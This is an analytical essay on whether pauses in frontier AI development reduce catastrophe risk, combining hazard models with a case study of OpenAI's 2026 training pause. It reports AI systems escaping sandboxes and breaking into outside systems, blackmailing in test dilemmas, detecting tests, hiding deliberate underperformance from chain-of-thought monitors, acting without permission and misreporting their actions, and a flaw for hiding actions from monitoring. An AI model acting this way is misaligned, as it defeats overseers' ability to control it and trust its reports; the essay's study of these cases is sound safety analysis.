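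Speed could also strain the people who respond to failures. If two new models cause serious incidents a year apart, the same security staff can deal with both, but if the incidents happen in the same week, the second may do far more damage because everybody is busy with the first. The danger of one advance would then depend on what else is happening, so *p* would not be 1.

The size of each step also matters. A developer that resumes with a large stock of chips might gain eight units in one training run instead of eight. Safety methods that worked on the previous model are more likely to fail across a gap that large. But the developer also introduces only one unfamiliar model instead of eight. If the danger came mainly from introducing each new model, regardless of its capability, and runs took as long as before, step hazard per month would be the same at any speed (*p* = 0), and skipping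 generations would make the climb safer.

Some safety measures also cost less when risky work happens all at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for signs of a new disease, which protects against every biological experiment under way at the time. In their model, a government that balances safety against consumption responds to faster progress with stricter precautions. With those precautions in place, and with common estimates of how quickly extra consumption loses its value, a brief acceleration adds to total risk only if *p* is above 2. They warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, since other precautions, such as safety equipment in each laboratory, can't be shared. The formula also depends on the government responding well and immediately, which seems optimistic in the first weeks after a pause.

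### Evidence that would help

None of these papers estimates *p* from data. Records of when testers and users find serious faults would be a good start. If people find nearly all of these faults in the first few days, cutting a month of testing to a week does little harm. If they are still finding serious faults after three months, a jump is much more dangerous.

Researchers could also compare the number of serious incidents per point of capability gained in slow and fast periods. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, so one possible comparison is between the periods before and after that date. If *p* were 2, new models should have caused about 1.9 times as many serious incidents per point gained in the later period, and about 3.6 times as many per month. If *p* were 1, the number per point would not have changed.

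The newer models are also more capable and have more users, and either could raise the number of incidents no matter how fast capabilities rise. A better study would compare developers with similar models but different gaps between releases. Even a good estimate would cover only ordinary incidents, which are common enough to count. A loss of control over AI might depend on speed in a different way, especially if it required several safeguards to fail at the same time.

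## What a pause does to safety research

In a worst case, nobody learns anything during a pause. How much good a pause can do depends on what researchers learn from existing models and whether the results still work on stronger ones.

### What researchers can learn from existing models

One opponent of pauses argued in 2023 that a pause would damage alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers would have had to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which this critic thought developers could already align fairly well. The critic argued that without new models to test against, researchers would have gone back to theory, and plausible but false ideas would have become widely accepted.

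The critic pointed to the period before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study. They wrote theory and ran toy experiments, and in the critic's view little of that work applies to language models. A pause today would be different because researchers would still have the strongest models anybody has built.

Amodei largely agrees with the critic about 2023, and compares aligning that year's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he expects researchers to learn a great deal from today's models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the extra time for more careful operations, alignment, testing and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model).

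Some recent discoveries support Amodei, because researchers made them without a new model. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire examined Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. In preliminary audits, he estimated that about 90% of its neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Many researchers had believed that neurons mix unrelated concepts, which would make a network much harder to read. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an important update but doubts it means researchers will soon solve interpretability.

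Existing models can also do some of the research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an AI system had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior. According to the German article *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, the system searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it and kept what worked. Scores improved on all ten benchmarks, and the models did not become less capable in general. But each benchmark measures one narrow fault, so the result is weak evidence about misbehavior that nobody has a test for.

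Other problems show up only in new models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which could make it harder to monitor. Researchers who had only the earlier models would have underestimated this ability. A pause after a dangerous-capability finding at least leaves researchers with the newest model, although it may be hard to test. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Its good behavior in tests is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

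A more recent version of the critic's argument relies on the view that trial and error makes alignment manageable. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic says developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment is easier than expected because people can fail many times and learn each time. A pause interrupts this process, but it does little harm while researchers still have failures to learn from, and they have plenty. Lindsey describes a growing need to investigate why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

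### Whether results carry over to stronger models

Interpretability methods that seemed to work on an artificially simple AI with 512 neurons failed on real language models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Those systems differed far more than one generation of leading models differs from the next, so researchers can expect methods to carry over better after a pause.

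*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It studied older Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

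The researchers then tried examples in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. These examples worked as well as the best test-like examples while using about 1/28 as much training text. They also improved behavior in broader automated audits, which training on the test-like examples did not. A developer that spends a pause training away the behavior that caused alarm could therefore get much better test results without making the model much safer.

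Later models provide some evidence that the better methods last. According to Anthropic's own summary, *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, while Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. Anthropic trained only Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the test, so later models' scores are stronger evidence.

However, other serious misbehavior occurred despite a perfect score on one test. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that some kinds of training carry over to very different situations.

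Both mainly concern new situations, and the evidence about stronger models is thinner. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. If the worst faults appear only in models that don't exist yet, researchers can't study them directly during a pause of any length. They can deliberately train existing models to misbehave and test remedies on them, but they would have to guess what the future faults will look like.

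### How Gan's model represents safety knowledge

Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock, *S*, that makes every later model less dangerous. The hazard at any time is:

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to *S* therefore halves the hazard. The main version of the model assumes that safety knowledge never loses its value and works equally well for weak and strong AI systems. This is optimistic, because alignment training has carried over unevenly so far.

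A month of research with 5% of compute, the usual share in Gan's scenario, adds 0.086 to *S*, which reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. This figure comes from a judgment in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* that having outside assessors limit each company's risk would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The group offered these numbers only as an example, and nobody has measured the figure derived from them.

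Gan represents the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and sets the productivity of safety research so that the result is 40%. The fall from 75% to 40% is therefore an input to the model, not a finding. This method may also overstate the effect of research, because the regime would reduce danger in other ways. A company might stop using a model that misbehaves, or choose a safer but more expensive design.

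More compute speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because researchers can learn from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, *s*:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)

Moving all compute into safety research multiplies safety's share by 20 but makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast. The size of that speedup is also an assumption about how research works.

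The next table applies these formulas to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. In Gan's scenario, capability research normally uses 50% of compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The last column, which isn't in Gan's paper, adds the effect of catch-up as compute keeps growing.

| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of learning | Later hazard removed by the year's research | Probability of catastrophe if capabilities then rise at their original pace | Probability if developers catch up |
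| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All serves customers | 0.5 | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Safety keeps 5%, the rest serves customers | 1 | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Capability research's share moves to safety | 2.2 | 89% | 15% | 20% |
| All goes to safety | 2.7 | 94% | 9% | 12% |

Catch-up raises the probability in every row, the opposite of its effect after a pause in which nobody learns anything. The results differ because a faster climb here also leaves researchers less time to learn. Developers finish the climb about seven months sooner than they would at the original pace, and seven months of ordinary safety research would have removed more than 40% of the remaining hazard.

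How much the jump matters depends on where the freed compute goes. If all of it serves customers, catch-up cancels most of the benefit of the pause, and the probability falls only from 75% to 70%. If capability research's share moves to safety, the pause keeps most of its benefit. The difference is larger if step hazard rises with the square of speed (a *p* of 2). Using all the freed compute to serve customers then leaves the probability at 78%, higher than with no pause, while moving capability research's share to safety leaves it at 24%.

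Developers can also do more safety research without pausing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a rule that raises safety research's share of compute from 5% to about 15% by taking compute from customers. Capabilities arrive on their original dates, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%, or to 51% if the developer does most of the extra safety research early. On these assumptions, a modest shift of compute without a pause reduces the probability of catastrophe more than a year's pause in which all compute serves customers.

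All of these figures depend on how productive safety research is. In the third row, at the original pace, the probability is 15% with Gan's figure for productivity, but it would be 38% if safety research were half as productive and 68% if it were a tenth as productive.

### A year or two, or many years

Amodei claims that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In a reply from the AI Futures Project, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the research.

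They disagree partly because they have different standards. A fall from 75% to 40% would be a large reduction, but few people would call the remaining risk small. To reach 5% with Gan's figures, a pause at the start would have to last nearly four years if safety research kept its usual share of compute. If it also got capability research's share, about 19 months would be enough, provided that capabilities then rose at their original pace. If safety research is less productive or its results transfer poorly to stronger models, Lifland's estimate of many years looks more realistic.

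The disagreement is also about what kind of problem alignment is. In his second essay, Amodei says people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz calls this an operational excellence theory of alignment in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that good operations and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. A year of careful work could help a lot if the main problem is carelessness, but nobody can say how long researchers will need if they still lack a basic idea.

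A pause can also give safety researchers much less time than its length suggests. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to pretraining, like the one Anthropic announced in November, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days if other research continues. The actual delay is probably slightly longer. Anthropic's researchers get six more weeks before they have to deal with the next model, but almost no extra time before much more dangerous ones.

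### Whether time is worth more near dangerous levels

Like AI Impacts, the AI Futures Project thinks time is worth most when models are close to very dangerous levels, so it wants most of any slowdown to come late in the takeoff period. Gan's main scenario gives the opposite answer. The value of one more month, in cumulative hazard avoided, is:

m × A − w

Here *m* is the safety knowledge that a month adds, *A* is all the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the state hazard of waiting with the current model. As capabilities rise, less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, and waiting becomes more dangerous. With the usual safety research, a month's pause at the start reduces hazard by 0.117, but from month 15.9, waiting another month does more harm than good. This happens at month 14.8 if all compute serves customers, and at month 16.7 if safety research gets capability research's share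 of compute.

This result depends on safety research being equally productive throughout. Gan also tries a version in which research on the final models produces three times as much knowledge as research on the first ones, and only half of what researchers learn at the start still works at the end. A year's pause then works best if it starts at month 9.2 instead of at the beginning, lowering the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

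By month 9.2, capability has covered less than a fifth of its range, so even this version doesn't support waiting until models are near the top. But a threefold rise in the productivity of alignment research may be too low an estimate. If Amodei's comparison with bacteria is even roughly right, productivity has risen far more than that since 2023 and could do so again.

A developer that makes a dangerous-capability finding late can only choose between pausing now and continuing. At month 15 in Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe in the rest of the takeoff period is about 65% without a pause. With catch-up, the same formulas give 63% after a year's pause in which all compute goes to serving customers, 50% if safety research keeps its usual 5% of compute, and 29% if safety research also gets capability research's share. In the last case, nearly three quarters of the remaining hazard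 comes from the year of waiting, so restricting the dangerous model during that year would reduce the hazard much further.

### Telling safety research from capability research

The pause that helps most in these calculations, one that allows safety research to continue, is also harder to supervise. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, as training from human feedback did when it made models both better behaved and more useful. Companies also know much more about their own experiments than a regulator does. A rule that all compute must serve outside customers avoids the problem, because auditors only have to check that nothing else is running. Carlsmith (2026) similarly argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that an international agreement to simply halt is easier to design than one that also allows alignment research and approves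 further steps.

Companies that want to exempt safety research from their own limits also have to distinguish it from other research. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on future models, but Amodei says safety work is exempt. According to Gan's second paper, the company estimates that about 6% of its research compute goes to safety. That estimate relies on staff's best efforts to label one week's work, so it would be a weak basis for enforcing a rule.

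The AI Futures Project's solution is to make companies publish the results of research done with their safety compute, and most of the code, instead of judging each experiment. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would then be paying for work that also benefited its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less relevant to the models they use. The group therefore suggests starting with about 5% of compute and raising the share to 25% if the arrangement works.

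Even honest safety research can add to the overhang. In one calculation, the AI Futures Project assumes that putting 25% of compute into safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability research. In Gan's scenario where a pause moves research compute to safety, safety gets 55% of compute. At the same ratio, that would advance capabilities as much as 11% spent on capability research. Under Gan's square-root rule, capability research would continue at almost half its usual speed, and developers would have several months' worth of new methods to use when the pause ended.

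## OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time, according to Fortune (2026). A security incident and a dangerous-capability finding both contributed to the pause, and a good deal of training continued throughout. Estimates of what a pause would do rely heavily on guesses, and this one provides some actual experience.

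### From the incident to the release

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software and had tried to cut them off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many copies worked together without permission, mostly to find answers to their test. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

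Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company traced the break-in to its own models the next day. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorized communication in late May, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July didn't grasp its significance.

OpenAI then stopped running its strongest models in research cluster jobs that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code and reviewed the other jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for release, including some training of Astra.

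On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue.

By August 18, smaller-scale training was under way, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 1, it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, at first to a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

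The formal designation therefore came four days after the largest run restarted and two days before the release. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and by September 1 the company believed it had them. Any pause the framework caused came while Critical capability was still only a possibility.

### What the incident stopped and what the finding stopped

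OpenAI's accounts link the two causes. On August 18, OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. 杨 reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said no single event had been decisive. But in its September 1 post, OpenAI said the two-week halt came after the incident and was meant to make its training systems more secure.

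The timing also suggests that the incident was the main cause of the halt. OpenAI traced the break-in to its models 18 days before it announced the finding about Astra. It didn't publish a start date for the halt, but if it stopped training within a few days of tracing the break-in, the two-week halt would have ended by August 7.

| What OpenAI did | Main cause | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
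| Stopped running its strongest models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | Incident | Jobs restarted one by one under new controls |
| Halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for release | Mainly the incident | Smaller runs were under way by August 18 |
| Monitored all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Incident | Became a standing requirement |
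| Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules | Finding | Many jobs were still waiting on August 18 |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools inside the company | Finding | Became a standing requirement, with a similar system for customers |
| Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Probably both | Restarted on August 28 |

On this reading, the dangerous-capability finding mostly restricted how OpenAI's staff could use Astra, and the halt in training was mostly a response to a failure that had already happened. The episode is therefore a weaker precedent than it looks for a pause triggered by a test result alone.

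The pause was also "narrower than the word implies", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Some Astra training and testing already met the new security rules and went ahead. Safety research was also interrupted, because it used the same systems as other research. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the new, more secure environments first. A developer that wants to use a pause for safety work may therefore spend the first weeks getting that work running again.

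### What the weeks paid for

Much of the security work consisted of applying protections that OpenAI already had. The company had been monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in. The monitors check a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. In retrospective tests, OpenAI found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

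A repair like this can be done in a few weeks because it requires no new discoveries, but the monitoring continues to use compute afterward. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. This percentage doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's compute. Even if everything OpenAI ran needed 20% more compute, that would cancel only about eight weeks of growth in chips at the worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year. That is still four times as long as the halt itself, so the ongoing monitoring requirement could slow OpenAI more than the pause did.

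On September 20, soon after the new protections were in place, a research model in training got onto the internet and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to keep it offline. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Detection was far faster than in July, when models had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week before OpenAI's own alarm, but OpenAI had again failed to keep a model isolated.

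OpenAI then stopped training, tests and tool use with its most powerful models for a second time. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, though OpenAI said they found no easy way to do so without its monitors noticing.

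So the August work had left serious weaknesses, even though OpenAI had considered its systems secure enough to restart the largest run. Outside reviewers found others. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers hadn't verified this.

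### Astra's test results

Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. In one test, which imitates the conditions behind the July incident, OpenAI gives a model an extremely hard hacking task and plants an easier target nearby that the model has no permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Sol made a substantial attack on that target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. (OpenAI's other posts give 56% and 48% for Sol.) The table shows this and other results for the two models, most of which were measured without the safeguards that protect customers.

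| Behavior tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get past a safety check that has just refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Fails to refuse a disguised request for harmful cyber help | 41% | 8.5% |
| Causes unintended harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
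| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Does something a user would strongly object to in a simulated coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% |

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the pause. OpenAI says it accelerated alignment training after the incident. But it also credits several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining data, that could not have been done in a two-week pause, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. OpenAI compared Astra with older models but not with Astra as it was before the pause, which would be the most useful comparison.

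It's also unclear whether Astra behaves as well outside tests as it does in them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned that it might be undergoing a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning effort it used. Apollo, which had three days for its work, concluded that the low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

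The coding simulation is OpenAI's best answer to this objection. It replays 54,218 tasks that staff had given to coding agents, so it resembles real work more closely. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model did this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is decent evidence of a real improvement, although a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

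The UK government's AI Security Institute got a worse result when it simulated hard hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulations when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Mint reports that Astra was more likely than Sol to make such attacks. The institute warned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in reality. Even so, Astra's 12% rate here and its zero rate in the planted-target test, which offered a similar temptation, suggest that the planted-target result doesn't generalize well.

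Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the July incident, drew a similar conclusion from OpenAI's figures. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he argued that a drop in specific misbehaviors from high rates to about zero looks like "whack-a-mole" rather than a cure for the underlying drives. OpenAI responded to part of this concern in a revision of its system card, saying that it hadn't built training tasks to target the planted-target test and had built several other tests only after training ended. This rules out training designed around those tests, but the training could still have reduced only the kinds of misbehavior OpenAI already knew about.

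Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. In one test, OpenAI told each model to do badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's attempts and fewer than 11% of Astra's. Astra can do more without writing down any reasoning, too. Monitors that also saw its actions did much better in most of OpenAI's sabotage tests, but OpenAI thinks it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming.

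Wider monitoring was one of the main results of the pause, though part of it works less well on the model that most worried OpenAI. OpenAI extended its monitors to more jobs in only weeks, but it doesn't yet know how to make the reasoning of a model like Astra reliable evidence again. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company would hold back scaling if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level. Transformer objected that OpenAI hadn't made clear what that level was.

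### Whether capabilities then rose faster

Without production safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while Sol scored 78.5%. On the harder ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%, according to OpenAI. These large gains are poor evidence that the pause led to faster progress afterward, because OpenAI had already found by August 6 that Astra's hacking skills might be Critical, and the large training run it held back until August 28 was for future versions of Astra.

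Independent measurements show an even bigger change in one ability. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing out its reasoning, Sol could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, while Astra could solve half of those that take 30.9 minutes. *Think Fast*, an earlier study of the same ability on a wider range of tasks, used data up to April 2026 to predict that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The same researchers then tested Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of probably 15 to 40 minutes.

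Astra was thus years ahead of that forecast. The chips and ideas that accumulated over a few weeks can't plausibly account for years of progress, especially in a model that was mostly complete before the large run resumed. If the pause had been longer, somebody would surely have cited Astra as the jump that critics of pauses predict. Abilities sometimes rise suddenly without any pause, which makes it harder to recognize a jump that a pause has caused.

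The models that came later are better evidence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna less than three weeks after Astra and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called the pace "breakneck". But release dates are a bad measure of how fast capabilities rise, because delaying one release brings it closer to the next. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the incident and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks".

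OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help, but canceled its release in late September. In internal tests, the model acted without asking permission and didn't accurately report what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will still use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI therefore kept the capability gained in pretraining, and could build on it while trying to correct the model's behavior. An overhang can form this way without any halt in training.

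GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Three Astra versions in three months don't show that progress sped up, because version numbers don't measure capability and one of them was never used by the public. METR publishes a more useful series, which tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete half the time. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases or measure them late. A series with such gaps can't show a burst of growth that lasts a few weeks.

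The expected jump was small in any case. If effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, a two-week halt postpones a gain of about 10%. Counting all 39 days from the discovery of the incident to the restart of the largest run raises this to about 30%, but only if nobody used the new chips or methods in the meantime. OpenAI did use some, since smaller training runs continued.

To make up the lost time over the following six months, OpenAI would have had to progress about 8% faster than usual to recover two weeks, or 21% faster to recover 39 days. Either change would be too small to detect with an estimate as imprecise as METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, which had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 times. OpenAI also resumed with extra monitoring, stopped again for 11 days in September and then canceled a model, and each of these could have hidden some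 catch-up.

A year-long pause across the industry could lead to a jump in capabilities that even crude measurements would detect, or it could drive away the money and staff that a jump depends on. A pause of a few weeks at one company could do neither, particularly when rivals kept training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause. Chip suppliers therefore still had other customers, and OpenAI could still learn from other developers' work.

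## Pauses that rivals do not join

The argument about a later jump in capabilities changes when only one developer pauses, as OpenAI did, because capabilities elsewhere keep rising and the paused developer loses some or all of its lead. A lead is the time a rival would need to match the present capability of the leading developer or country.

Suppose capability rises by one unit a month everywhere, and the leading company is three months ahead when it pauses for six. Its nearest rival draws level after three months and is three units ahead when the leader resumes. If the leader then makes up all the progress it missed, it ends up three units above the rival. The capability of the world's strongest model therefore doesn't rise for the first three months of the pause, and later jumps by three units. A longer pause wouldn't make that jump any bigger, because the rival would already have made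 the rest of the gains.

The paused company's capabilities may rise very fast after the pause. It can use its own stored methods and whatever its rivals have published, and it can see which methods worked at full scale. But much of that rise is through levels that other developers have already reached, so people have some experience with models that capable.

AI companies usually hold the lead only briefly. GPT-4 stayed at the top of a capabilities index from Epoch AI for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A leading company that paused for six months would therefore probably lose first place. More developers would then be close to the frontier, and each would have less room to slow down if it found something alarming.

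In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore doesn't commit to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that by the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development. They said competitive pressure prevented any single company from slowing down.

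### Less careful rivals

One opponent of pauses made a broader version of this argument in 2023. If only some Western countries paused, the researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs with developers elsewhere, which they could do remotely. Other governments would invest more, hoping to overtake the countries that had paused. Some developers would continue illegally on chips rented abroad. As other countries caught up, pressure to lift the pause would grow, so governments would be unlikely to lift it gradually. If that is right, a one-sided pause is especially likely to end with a rapid rise in capabilities.

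The AI Futures Project thinks an American pause would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. It also says American companies can't yet keep out government spies, so racing ahead might give China superhuman AI soon after the United States had it. A country that used a pause to improve security could end up with a larger lead when it mattered most.

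The group says the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. This relies on the overhang, the stored chips and methods that critics worry about. Because the overhang would also help a paused country regain its position, a government that paused alone would have a reason to let it build up.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks a deal is probably necessary, because the American lead is far shorter than the many years he believes safety requires. Amodei objects to pausing partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

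### How much China depends on American models

Most measurements of the gap are close to the AI Futures Project's range.

- Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI.
- The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
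- An American government center put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It saw a widening gap, but an independent index showed a fairly steady one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

These figures describe a race in which both sides are advancing, so they don't show how fast Chinese developers would advance if American companies stopped. That depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American models. American security agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The essay *America First* suggests that slowing American companies alone might therefore slow everyone, even without a treaty, but says that this is speculation and that nobody has measured how much of a new Chinese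 model's capability comes from American ones. It also notes that Chinese developers invented several techniques that American companies now use.

In late 2026, American companies made their models harder to distill, and the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow from between three and six months to about nine. A wider gap could be due to a shortage of chips, the difficulty of copying models, or both, so it would not be a clear test of either.

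### Why a halted leader can stay ahead for longer

A follower six months behind might seem to need six months to reach a leader that stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why it could take twice as long. In his model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and knowledge. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap:

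follower's speed = *a* + *δ* × *G*

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the gap in capability and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

Suppose the follower is six units behind and keeps pace with the leader at one unit a month. It gets 0.2 units from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, so *δ* is 0.8/6, or about 0.133. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. With three units to go, diffusion adds only 0.4 units a month, and with one unit to go it adds about 0.13. After six months the follower is still 1.9 units behind, and it needs another six months to close that gap. The general formula for the time it takes to draw level is:

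*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

With these numbers, *T* is about 12.1 months.

Gan's full model also lets research speed up as compute grows and models improve. Gan took from the AI Futures Project's estimates a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to reach a halted leader, then calculated how much diffusion would make those two numbers consistent. In the full model, the follower would have to get 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. Because the 81% was calculated from the 12 months, it is not a measurement and doesn't independently support the 12 months. In the simpler constant-speed version, a four-month lead would require a diffusion share of 94%, and an eight-month lead would require 58%.

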